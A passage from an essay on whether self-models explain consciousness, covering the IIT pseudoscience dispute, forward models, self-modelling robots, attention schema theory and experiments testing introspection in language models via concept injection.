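These problems became part of a public dispute in September 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They had two complaints, according to Zimmer (2025) in the *New York Times*. The first results of the adversarial experiment had attracted attention as a test of IIT, but the critics thought the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. They also objected to the theory's implications for simple systems, including the possibility that plants are slightly conscious. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* adds that they singled out the claim that a grid of inactive logic gates could be conscious.

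The letter did not deny that IIT had intellectual merit. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reports that the signatories worried about IIT's influence on the care of coma patients, the regulation of AI, research on stem cells and animals, and abortion. The article also quotes the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who thought signing the letter was irresponsible because public infighting could damage a young field.

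*Nature Neuroscience* published a fuller exchange in March 2025. The critics made their case in a commentary under the name "IIT-Concerned". Tononi and colleagues replied that the original letter had "much fervor and little fact", and that the commentary had only added a veneer of philosophy. In a third piece, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined the charge and looked for lessons for the field. *Scientific American* quotes them as defending researchers' "right to be wrong" about consciousness.

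The critics were right that the adversarial experiment did not test IIT's central claim. One of them, the psychologist Joel Snyder, told Zimmer that other theories could have generated the same predictions. But IIT's supporters committed in advance to a prediction about lasting synchrony and accepted that it had failed, which is unusual in pseudoscience, even if they blamed the measurements.

The charge fits some parts of IIT better than others. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether complex responses to a magnetic pulse disappear when people lose consciousness. But they can't test whether a grid has an experience of empty space, because a grid can't report one and the theory doesn't predict that it could. Barrett and colleagues point out that real physical systems have no definite Φ. This is a serious defect in a theory meant to measure consciousness, but mathematicians may be able to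 repair it, and unfinished mathematics is common in young sciences.

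## How systems model themselves, and why self-models have been tied to consciousness

Engineers can build a self-model, check its predictions and switch it off to see what changes, whereas nobody can calculate Φ for a real physical system. The simplest self-model is the forward model, which predicts the sensory result of a motor command.

### Predicting the results of one's own movements

When the eyes turn to the right, the image of a room slides across the back of each eye, just as it would if the eyes stayed still and the room moved to the left. The image alone can't show which happened, but the brain also has a copy of the command it sent to the eye muscles. A forward model can use that copy to predict the shift.

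Suppose that a command should shift the image by 10 units and that the image actually shifts by 13. The forward model accounts for 10 of them, and the brain attributes the rest to the world:

$$\text{movement in the world} = \text{observed shift} - \text{predicted shift} = 13 - 10 = 3$$

Anyone can make this mechanism fail by closing one eye and pressing gently on the side of the other through the lid. The finger moves the eye without any command to the eye muscles, so the mechanism predicts no movement and the room seems to jump.

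A forward model can also be out of date. If an eye muscle weakens, a command that used to shift the image by 10 units might shift it by only 8. The calculation then gives −2, and a motionless room appears to move. One such error doesn't reveal whether the room moved or the prediction was bad. But movements in the world vary, whereas a bad prediction causes the same error every time, so the model can improve by correcting part of each error. If *u* is the size of the command and *g* is the shift that the model expects per unit of command, a simple rule is

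$$g_{\text{new}} = g + 0.25 \times \frac{\text{observed} - \text{predicted}}{u}$$

If *g* starts at 1 and the correct value is 0.8, *g* falls to 0.95 after one movement and to about 0.81 after ten. It now describes a property of the body, the strength of a muscle.

Cleeremans explains that a forward model usually works with an inverse model, which starts from a goal and produces a command. To shift the image by 10 units with the weakened muscle, the inverse model must issue a command of 12.5. The forward model learns from what happens when the system acts, so it could not develop in a system that cannot act.

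Cleeremans also mentions a proposal by Chris Frith and colleagues that damage to forward models could explain delusions of control, in which people with schizophrenia believe that something else is moving their bodies. In the example above, a missing prediction would make all 13 units seem to come from the outside world. The sense of having caused a movement may therefore depend partly on a subtraction. But a few lines of code could do this subtraction, which separates one source of change from another without representing a self.

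### Models of bodies, attention and minds

Other self-models represent more of the system:

| What the model represents | What it predicts | What it helps to control |
|---|---|---|
| A movement | The sensory result of a command | The movement, and how the system interprets what it senses |
| The body | Where each part is and where a movement would take it | Reaching, walking and avoiding obstacles |
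| Attention | Where attention is, where it will go and what it will make clearer | Shifts of attention |
| Mental states | Whether a memory or judgement is likely to be right | Whether to act, check or ask someone else |

*The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) divides the brain's model of the body into two parts. One describes the body's shape and current position, and the other predicts what the body will do next. The description leaves out details such as bones and tendons, and it can outlast the body part it describes. Many people who have lost an arm still feel one there. This matters for theories of consciousness because it suggests that people feel the arm in the model rather than the arm itself.

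A model of one's own mental states can be just as practical. For example, someone who predicts that she will forget an appointment can set an alarm so that she doesn't miss it.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that built a model of its own body. Engineers normally write such models by hand, and a model of that kind becomes wrong as soon as something breaks. This robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted, but no information about how its parts fitted together. It worked out its shape as follows:

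1. The robot made a random movement and recorded the tilt.
2. A program generated 15 simulated bodies and adjusted them until they roughly reproduced the recorded tilt.
3. The program searched for a movement about which the 15 models disagreed as much as possible.
4. The robot made that movement, and the program used the result to revise the models. It then returned to step 3.
5. After 16 movements, the program took the most accurate model, tried out ways of moving forward in simulation and sent the best one to the robot.

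Step 3 makes the trials more informative. If two models both predict that lifting a certain leg will tilt the body 5 degrees to the left, lifting it can't show which model is better. If one predicts 5 degrees to the left for some other movement and the other predicts 20 degrees to the right, a single trial will count against at least one of them. Bongard told *Scientific American* that the process was roughly like natural selection, in which the fitter models propagate and the others die off.

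The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program started again from its best model, now changing only the lengths of the limbs and not their arrangement. It detected the shortened leg and produced a new way of moving. The robot, which had thrown itself forward a little like an inchworm before the damage, now hobbled.

To find out whether choosing the movements mattered, the researchers compared this method with two that used random movements. They ran each method 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it:

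| Method | Correct arrangement of parts | Average error before damage | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements chosen for disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |
| Random movements, models revised after each | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Random movements, models built at the end | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |

With only 30 attempts each, the difference between 13 correct arrangements and 7 or 8 could easily be luck. The errors are firmer evidence, especially after the damage, when the chosen movements at least halved them. The best method still got the arrangement wrong more often than right, and the robot couldn't observe its own body to check, so the researchers used the attempt whose models agreed most with one another. Agreement was a reasonable but imprecise guide, since the correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.43.

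The model let the program test walking patterns in simulation, whereas learning by physical trial and error would have taken hundreds or thousands of attempts. But a robot's recovery from damage doesn't prove that it has a self-model; to find out, one has to examine how the robot works internally. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes a second family of methods, in which a damaged robot finds an effective way of moving without first modelling its own body.

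Random movements can also be risky for a robot that is already damaged. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) therefore presents a method that avoids them and infers the damage from motion readings taken while the robot tries to walk as usual.

### Picking one's own body out of a crowd

Many newer robots learn about their bodies from cameras. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that two earlier systems of this kind assumed that the robot's body had already been identified in the image. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, removed that assumption. They used a humanoid robot with 29 joints and a fixed external camera. The program received the robot's joint angles and the outlines of two bodies, but no label identifying which outline was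 the robot's. The other body was a person or, in simulation, an identical robot.

The program learned from the contrast between pictures taken at the same moment as the robot's joint angles, in which one of the bodies must match the angles, and pictures from other moments, in which probably neither body does. After training, it picked the right body in 99.7% of new pictures with a person and 99.5% of those with an identical robot. Given the same scenes and joint angles, the general-purpose AI models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored between 43% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

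The researchers then used the chosen outlines to train a three-dimensional self-model that predicts which points in space the robot's body would occupy for any set of joint angles. When they deliberately mislabelled half of the outlines, the self-model became useless, so the robot had to distinguish itself from others before it could learn the shape of its own body.

The robot used the model to reach for a small lamp and got within 10 centimetres in 44 of 50 attempts. This is a generous standard for a hand about 14 centimetres long, though the lamp did light up at that distance. In a harder test, the robot had to reach the lamp through a round hole in a board, and 10 of 14 planned movements succeeded. The model covers the body's shape but not its weight or balance, so the researchers had to hold the robot up when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

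Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model can fit pictures of a robot well and still be wrong about how its joints work. Their model explicitly represents the position and direction of each joint. On a real arm, it predicted the tip's position with a typical error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a standard model they had calibrated.

Chen and colleagues present their humanoid as a step towards bodily self-representation. Theorists who connect self-models with consciousness claim more, though they don't all try to explain the same thing. When a woman looks at a red apple, she experiences red, believes that she is having an experience, and has a sense that she is the one having it. A theory could explain any one of these without explaining the others.

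### Recognising oneself in a mirror

The roboticist Junichi Takeno declared his robot conscious when its predictions matched what happened. Recurrent neural networks controlled the robot and predicted what would happen at the next step, and the system then compared each prediction with the outcome. Takeno argued that consciousness arises when a system's cognition is consistent with its behaviour. The robot also recognised itself in a mirror, which Reggia and colleagues call impressive because biologists use a mirror test to assess self-awareness in animals.

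Prediction makes self-recognition possible. Suppose a robot moves forwards, moves backwards or stops at each step. Its reflection does the same every time, while another robot moving at random would match it on a third of the steps. The other robot would match ten steps in a row only once in 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, attempts. A program could therefore identify the reflection by counting matches. The humanoid that Chen and colleagues trained solves a harder version of this problem, because it has to match 29 joint angles to an outline.

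Passing the mirror test is therefore weaker evidence of self-understanding in a robot than in an animal. A chimpanzee that sees a mark on its face in a mirror and touches it has done something nobody designed it to do, so the behaviour may reflect a wider understanding of itself. Takeno's robot was built with a mechanism suited to the task.

A more basic problem with his criterion for consciousness is that it would count the brain in the eye-movement example as conscious when the image shifted by the expected 10 units but not when it shifted by 13. People are often more aware of what they didn't expect. They stop noticing the clothes on their skin, which feel exactly as expected, but notice a wasp on their sleeve at once.

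A defender could reply that having an accurate self-model makes the robot conscious, even when a prediction fails, and that a match is only a sign that it has one. This answers the objection about surprises, but it abandons the criterion Takeno used and gives no reason to think that an accurate self-model comes with experience. Takeno's mechanism helps to explain one part of the sense of self, recognising one's own body. The claim that the robot is conscious rests on his definition of consciousness.

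### The experience of being someone

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger tries to explain the feeling of being someone at all. In *Being No One* (2003), he argued that the brain has a self-model, which it can't recognise as a model, but that selves don't exist as things in their own right.

Metzinger thinks we mistake the brain's model of us for ourselves, much as someone reading a map would take the "you are here" dot to be herself if the map were detailed enough to fill her whole view and she could find no sign that anyone had drawn it. The body constantly sends the brain signals about posture, balance and touch, which keep the self-model active whenever we are awake. We have no access to the processing that turns these signals into a model, so we experience only the result. Metzinger calls such a model transparent because we look through it without noticing it.

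Illusions of body ownership fit this account. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people can come to feel that a body part belongs to them when they see it move in time with their own movements. This can happen with a rubber hand, and the feeling persists even though people know the hand is rubber. That is what we would expect if the self-model is transparent, meaning that people don't experience it as a model even when they know they have one.

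However, transparency alone can't be enough, because a simple machine can't recognise its self-model as a model either. The four-legged robot had no information about how its program produced the simulated bodies, and hardly anyone would conclude that it felt like someone.

Metzinger doesn't claim that a self-model is enough for consciousness. He also requires a single, unified model of the world, whose contents appear to the system as present now. The self-model gives this world a centre. This answers the case of the robot, which had no such model of the world. But it means that the other requirements have to explain why there is any experience, while the self-model explains why the experience seems to belong to someone. Metzinger can accept this division, though it makes self-modelling a poor candidate for a correlate of consciousness in general, as opposed to the ordinary kind that is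 centred on a self.

### Modelling attention and claiming awareness

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, tries to explain why people believe they are conscious. His attention schema theory, which he first proposed in 2011, starts from the problem of controlling attention. The brain can process only a few things deeply at a time, so it has to shift its resources from one thing to another. Graziano suggests that a model of its own attention, the attention schema, helps it do this, much as a model of the body helps it control movement.

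Like the model of the body, the attention schema leaves out the underlying mechanism, so it contains nothing about neurons or competing signals. When a woman attends to an apple, the schema describes something nonphysical inside her that takes hold of the apple and makes it vivid. If asked what is going on, she reports what the schema describes, saying that she is aware of the apple and that her awareness doesn't seem to be physical.

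Wilterson and Graziano tested whether such a model helps to control attention. They trained a small neural network to play a game on a grid of 100 pixels. A ball falls from the top over ten steps, changing direction at an unpredictable point, and the network has to catch it with a paddle at the bottom. Random noise turns about half the pixels black, which makes the ball hard to find. The network's attention is a square of nine pixels that removes all the noise inside it. The attention schema is a second grid that shows where the square is but nothing about the ball.

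On each of 10 steps, the network gained half a point if the ball was inside the square and lost half a point if it wasn't, so the best possible score was 5. With the attention schema, it scored about 3.5, which means it kept its attention on the ball for about 8.5 steps. A network trained without the schema scored only about 0.4, or about 5.4 steps. The score also fell sharply when the researchers switched off the schema in a network that had learned to use it.

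The second network may have failed simply because it had less information. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the picture already shows where attention is, because the square is a clear patch surrounded by noise. This reply is only partly convincing, because about 2% of noisy nine-pixel patches contain, by chance, no more than one black pixel and so look as clear as the square with the ball inside it. With several dozen possible positions, a single picture will often contain a false match. The network could use its record of earlier steps to rule out false matches, but this is much harder than reading the square's position from a second grid. The researchers also acknowledge that a larger network, or one with more training, might have managed without the schema.

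Another group removed the most artificial feature of the test, which was that the researchers had wired in the schema themselves. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, gave their network a spare square that it could move however it liked. In their version of the game, the best possible tracking score was 4:

| Condition | Tracking score |
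|---|---|
| Network uses the spare square as it has learned to | 3.74 |
| Spare square always copies the position of attention | 3.73 |
| Spare square moves at random after training | 0.93 |
| Network trains without a spare square | −0.39 |

The network had learned to use the square to keep track of its attention, though not by making an exact copy. A separate program could locate the network's attention 60% of the time from the picture alone, and 81% of the time from the picture and the square together. The square was most useful at moderate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the area of attention was black, for example, the position of attention was obvious from the picture, so the square added little. Piefke and colleagues trained just one network for each level of noise, so the details may not be reliable, but the overall pattern makes sense because a model of attention is useful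 when attention is otherwise hard to locate.

An attention schema may also have social uses. According to *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), networks with an attention schema are better at judging what other networks are attending to, and pairs of them do better at a joint painting task.

Wilterson and Graziano rely on experiments with people to link the attention schema to awareness, since none of the work above tests that link. A picture that someone doesn't consciously see can still attract their attention, but they then have trouble deliberately keeping their attention on it, or ignoring it when it is a distraction. The theory predicts this loss of control if awareness depends on the schema that controls attention. But workspace theory also links awareness to flexible control, so the result doesn't clearly favour Graziano's theory.

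The main objection to attention schema theory is that it explains why people say and believe they have experiences, but not the experiences themselves. Wilterson and Graziano reply that everything we believe about ourselves, including that we are conscious, must come from information in the brain. They see no need to explain a further, non-physical feeling if the attention schema supplies that information. They prefer to call awareness a caricature, not an illusion, because it is a distorted picture of attention, which is real.

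Their premise is hard to deny, but a belief can come from a model and still be true. The belief that there is an apple on the table also comes from information in the brain, and the apple is real. The reply does weaken a common argument for experience as something extra. If people would be certain that they had it whether or not they did, their certainty is poor evidence for it.

Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to whether their network is conscious. It has a very simple version of the information that, according to their theory, leads people to think they are conscious. But it can't think or say anything about that information, so it doesn't have the belief in its own awareness that the theory is meant to explain.

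### Learning about one's own representations

Cleeremans aims to explain experience itself. He starts with a neural network that has learned to recognise faces. Whenever it receives a picture of a face, a certain pattern of activity appears and affects what the network does. Cleeremans says this knowledge is *in* the network but not *for* the network, because nothing in the network represents the fact that it has detected a face.

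It lacks the meta-representation that Cleeremans thinks consciousness requires, in addition to representations of high enough quality. These two requirements give several reasons why something in the brain might stay unconscious:

- It exists only in the strengths of the connections between neurons, not in a pattern of activity.
- The pattern of activity is too weak, as when a word flashes by too quickly to see.
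- The pattern is strong, but nothing else in the system represents it. Cleeremans thinks blindsight may be an example.
- The pattern is so strong that it triggers behaviour automatically. He is unsure whether this counts as unconscious, because a person can become aware of an automatic action by attending to it.

Cleeremans regards forward models as a promising way for a system to develop representations of its own states. A forward model already takes the system's state and actions as input. If the system also feeds the model's predictions back in as though they were perceptions, it can try out a series of actions without performing them, which is a simple form of thinking. To predict what other people will do, a system also has to model what they want and believe, and it could then apply the same kind of model to itself. On this view, we may come to understand our own minds partly by learning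 to understand other people's.

Cleeremans's theory remains a sketch. He says researchers have found it difficult to build networks that develop rich representations of their own states, probably because they usually train each network in isolation. He and his colleagues later built simple versions in which one network learns to bet on whether another network's answer is right. They also stated the theory more strongly, claiming that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world.

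Critics of theories like this one ask why a brain should make one of its own unconscious states conscious by representing it, since thinking about a stone doesn't make the stone conscious.

The usual reply is that the stone isn't part of the person's mind. When she represents her own perception of a face, she becomes aware that she is seeing a face, and on this theory that awareness is what it means for the perception to be conscious. The reply works well for access consciousness, since a system that represents its own states can report them and act on them. For phenomenal consciousness, it mostly restates the theory. In later work, Cleeremans added that the system must have learned to care about its own states. This rules out the betting networks if they don't care whether they win, but it leaves unclear what caring involves in a network, beyond learning from reward.

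The requirement that the system have *learned* about its representations raises a further difficulty. Suppose a programmer copies every connection strength from a trained network into a new one. The two networks now process information in exactly the same way, though only the first has learned anything. If only the first can be conscious, consciousness depends on a system's history, and no kind of information processing is enough for it. If both can be conscious, learning is just one way to acquire the right kind of self-model, and a programmer could install one directly.

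## Self-models without consciousness, and consciousness without a self-model

Experiments on movement suggest that people often aren't conscious of what their self-models do, as they would be if a self-model were enough for consciousness. In 1998, Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked volunteers to draw straight lines on a tablet while watching only the result on a screen. On some trials, a computer turned the displayed line by up to 10 degrees. To make it look straight, the volunteers had to move their hands at an angle, which they did with little trouble. But when the experimenters asked which way their hands had gone, the volunteers gave answers much closer to straight ahead.

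People do notice larger distortions. *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories* describes an experiment in which 14 people walked towards targets in virtual reality while the display sometimes turned their path to one side. They judged the displayed movement to be their own on 95.7% of undistorted trials but only 6% of trials with a 30-degree distortion. The average threshold for noticing a distortion was about 15 degrees. When they also had to do a mental task, they missed more of the distortions between 10 and 15 degrees but walked the same paths, so their steering didn't seem to depend on their awareness.

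People can also correct outright mistakes without noticing. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* mentions earlier evidence from eye movements and offers typing as a more complex example.

None of this requires much of a self-model. Someone who sees a line veering left can push it to the right without predicting anything. A 2006 experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer is stronger evidence of a self-model, because the correction made people miss. They rotated the movement of a cursor by 45 degrees, told the volunteers, and had them compensate by aiming at a neighbouring target 45 degrees the other way. The cursor hit the intended target at once, but drifted away from it as the volunteers continued. Even when the cursor hit that target, its movement was 45 degrees off what the volunteers' aim predicted. A forward model corrects that difference even if the person doesn't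 want it to.

The drift seems to depend on the cerebellum, where many neuroscientists think the brain keeps its forward models. In 2010, Jordan Taylor, Nola Klemfuss and Richard Ivry reported that people with cerebellar damage drifted less. The correction here worked against the conscious goal, so the goal can't be what makes the correction conscious. In the experiments on unconscious gating, by contrast, one could say that the gating served a conscious goal.

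Still, forward models may contribute to awareness. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes a proposal by Blakemore and colleagues that people's awareness of moving comes from the forward model's prediction and not from feedback. In one experiment that fits this idea, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex considerably delayed a hand movement but had little effect on when people felt the hand move. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* describes another such experiment, in which surgeons stimulated patients' premotor or sensory cortex while the patients moved. Stimulating either area disrupted the movement, but only premotor stimulation dramatically altered patients' awareness of it.

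This would explain why Fourneret and Jeannerod's volunteers thought their hands had gone roughly where they meant them to go. *Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements* reports a similar result. People who were trying to draw lines while their virtual body drew ellipses began to draw ellipses too, but afterwards said they had drawn lines as instructed. They said this informally, which is weaker evidence than a planned measurement. If people are aware of the prediction but not of the correction, then part of a self-model can be conscious while another part isn't, and something other than being in a self-model must determine which parts are conscious.

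### The cricket that mutes its own song

A corollary discharge is a signal from the motor system that changes how an animal processes the sensations its own movement causes. A male cricket sings by opening and closing its wings, loudly enough to dull its own hearing. Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, identified a single neuron on each side of the body that inhibits the cricket's auditory neurons while it sings. According to the University of Cambridge's *Corollary discharge mechanism during singing*, the circuit that produces the song's rhythm also drives this neuron, which connects directly to neurons of the auditory pathway.

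A singing cricket's wings also create enough wind to trigger the wind-sensitive hairs at its rear that warn it of predators. To find out why singers don't keep startling themselves, Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, removed crickets' wings and legs and used a drug to make the nervous system produce the song's rhythm. The animals made no sound and moved no air, yet a cell in the escape pathway responded 40% to 95% less to outside wind during each chirp in the rhythm. The inhibition began about 6 milliseconds after the command to open the wings, so it must come from the command, though not through the neuron that mutes the song.

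Whether such a signal counts as a model depends on how much it predicts. It arrives when the wind would arrive, so it predicts the timing, but it doesn't seem to separate the cricket's own wind from wind from other sources. Suppose a chirp produces 10 units of wind and a predator adds 3. A forward model subtracts the expected 10 and leaves the predator's 3. Muting everything by 70% leaves 3 units without a predator and 3.9 with one, which is a much less useful difference. The cricket's signal is closer to the gating of reflexes in a walking cat's spinal cord than to a forward model.

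The evidence for a model is stronger in some electric fish. In 1981, Curtis Bell reported that if an artificial stimulus repeatedly follows a fish's own electric pulse, the fish's nervous system learns to cancel it. When the stimulus stops, cells in a structure that resembles the cerebellum briefly show the opposite of their earlier response. The cancelling signal therefore predicts what will happen as well as when, and it changes if the prediction is wrong, which makes it a forward model in the strict sense.

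Neither animal is a clear counterexample, because insects and fish may be conscious. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects have experiences because their brains combine information about the world and their own moving bodies into a single model. Anyone who cites the cricket as an unconscious self-modeller assumes that Barron and Klein are wrong. But even if crickets are conscious, the muting neuron is unlikely to be the reason, because it runs through the nerve cord and Barron and Klein's argument is about structures in the brain.

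### What self-modelling robots show

Robots provide clearer examples of self-models than animals do, because researchers can inspect a robot's model directly. Few people think that the four-legged robot or the humanoid that learned to pick out its own outline is conscious. If neither is, then a model of one's own body isn't sufficient for consciousness.

The evidence that these robots lack experience is mostly that we find it hard to believe they have any, as with other artefacts. The human experiments are better evidence that self-models can operate without experience, because the participants were conscious and could report what they hadn't noticed. However, engineers fully understand why the robots' self-models are useful, so the usefulness of a self-model doesn't show that it comes with experience.

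### Whether language models can detect their own states

Language models are harder to judge because they can also produce descriptions of themselves. They learned to do this from text in which people describe their inner lives, so a convincing self-description is little evidence that a model has examined its own processing. Researchers therefore compare a model's self-descriptions with what they know about that processing.

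Some researchers are looking for privileged access in language models, which means knowing about oneself in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models predicted these answers better than other models trained on the same answers did, which suggested that they had privileged access.

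Some later tests found no advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgements about language with the probabilities they assigned to words and sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell if their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well.

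Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried a more direct approach. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models he tested. He changed a model's internal activity and asked whether it had noticed:

1. He recorded the activity when the model was about to discuss a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference, *v*, represents the concept.
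2. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.
3. On injection trials, he added the concept to the activity *h* in one layer of the network, with a strength α:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

4. A second model checked whether the answer claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

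The order in step 4 matters because a model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, though its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better or worse.

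Lindsey found that injections did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which suggests that a general bias toward yes does not explain the results. Random patterns had to be injected much more strongly than concepts to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

Many of the failures resemble unconscious influence. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

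In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he injected the word's concept into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. So the model seems to compare its output with an earlier intention, much as a forward model compares a movement with a prediction.

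### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama on 31.7%, but they named the right concept on at most 13.9% and 12.9%, respectively. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it, and then make up a concept.

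Their controls were less reassuring than Lindsey's. At many layers, an injection made the models as likely to say that *another* model had received one as to say that they had. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It claimed to detect injections more often than that, so some of the effect remains, but much of it may be a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

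Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suggest in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may be detecting anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody altered its activity. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often mistook these trials for injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

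Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could pass Lindsey's test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeded a threshold. Such a rule would detect a change without representing it as a change to itself. They conclude that passing this test doesn't show that models can introspect, but they leave open whether models can.

A newer test makes some of the simpler explanations less likely. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten places in a prompt and asked which place it was, or whether there had been no injection. A general tendency to say yes can't identify the place, and guessing among the ten would give 10%:

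| Model | Found the right place after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Injecting random patterns of the same strength lowered accuracy to below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance. But the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the averages would probably be lower for ordinary concepts. Llama also gave many false alarms. With one set of labels, it reported a location for the injection on about 87% of trials that had none.

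Zou and colleagues think that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. A thermostat's sensor also reports an internal state, and the harder question is whether anything in the model represents such a state as the model's own.

Training strongly affects what models report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a version of Gemma with only its initial training claimed to detect injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. It learned to tell the difference during later training on preferred and rejected answers. But later training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind refusals, correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. So we shouldn't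 trust a model's denial of inner states any more than a claim to have them.

Researchers can also train models to report their states. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) does this with small models, which otherwise tend to answer yes after an injection. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, uses states that occur in normal operation. Many models divide some of their layers into "experts" and use only a few for each word. Geiping asked models which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a particular word. By guessing, one model would be right only once in 256 tries. He found that models could learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. He compares this ability to the sense of where one's limbs are, because anyone with access to the computation can check the answer.

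Without such training, a state can affect a model but not appear in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pattern of activity that represents pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and they could detect it where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. But when they asked the untrained model about it in several ways, none produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. This fits Cleeremans's description of information that is in a network but not available for the network itself to use.

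These models count against self-modelling as a correlate of consciousness only if they aren't conscious, and nobody knows whether they are. If they aren't, Geiping's models have accurate knowledge of their own states without consciousness. If they are, it would still be strange for them to have become conscious only when they learned to name their experts. Lindsey says his experiments don't address subjective experience. Even perfect detection would show only that information about a state was available for report, which is evidence of access consciousness at most.

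### Experience without a self

A self-model might be necessary for consciousness even if it isn't sufficient. The main evidence that it isn't necessary comes from people who report having had experiences without a self. Users of psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin and LSD sometimes report ego dissolution, in which the boundary between themselves and the world weakens or disappears. In 2016, Matthew Nour and colleagues published an eight-item questionnaire about ego dissolution, based on a survey of 691 people. Respondents reported much more ego dissolution with psychedelics than with cocaine or alcohol.

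Raphaël Millière and colleagues (2018) argue that such reports describe different kinds of loss. Some people stop thinking about their lives and plans but still feel that they have a body in a particular place. Others lose the sense of their body. Losing one part of the self-model doesn't show that experience is possible without any of it, so the most relevant reports are the rarer ones in which people lose all sense of self.

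Metzinger, who argued in 2003 that the brain's self-model produces the feeling of being someone, has since studied meditators who report awareness with no self, thoughts or sense of time. He calls this minimal phenomenal experience and thinks it may be the simplest form of consciousness. In 2021, he and Alex Gamma published a 92-question survey about it. They received 3,627 responses from meditators, and 1,403 were usable.

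These reports may be unreliable. The respondents chose to take part in a survey about pure awareness, and many belonged to traditions that teach that the self is an illusion. They were also describing the experience from memory, and may have experienced a self without remembering it, just as someone who says "I didn't see it" may have seen it too faintly to say so.

The reports also leave unclear how a meditator can remember an experience as *hers* if nobody seemed to be having it. One answer is that the brain stores the experience without a self and adds the owner on recall, just as someone who dreams of being another person can later remember the dream as her own. This would remove the contradiction but make the memory less reliable, since recalling the experience would change it.

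"Contentless" may also be too strong. The themes Gamma and Metzinger found in the answers include peace, bliss, silence and luminosity, which all sound like content. The reports are similar across several practices, so these doubts don't justify dismissing them. But the doubts leave open whether the self was absent or just very faint.

### Whether a thinner self-model remains

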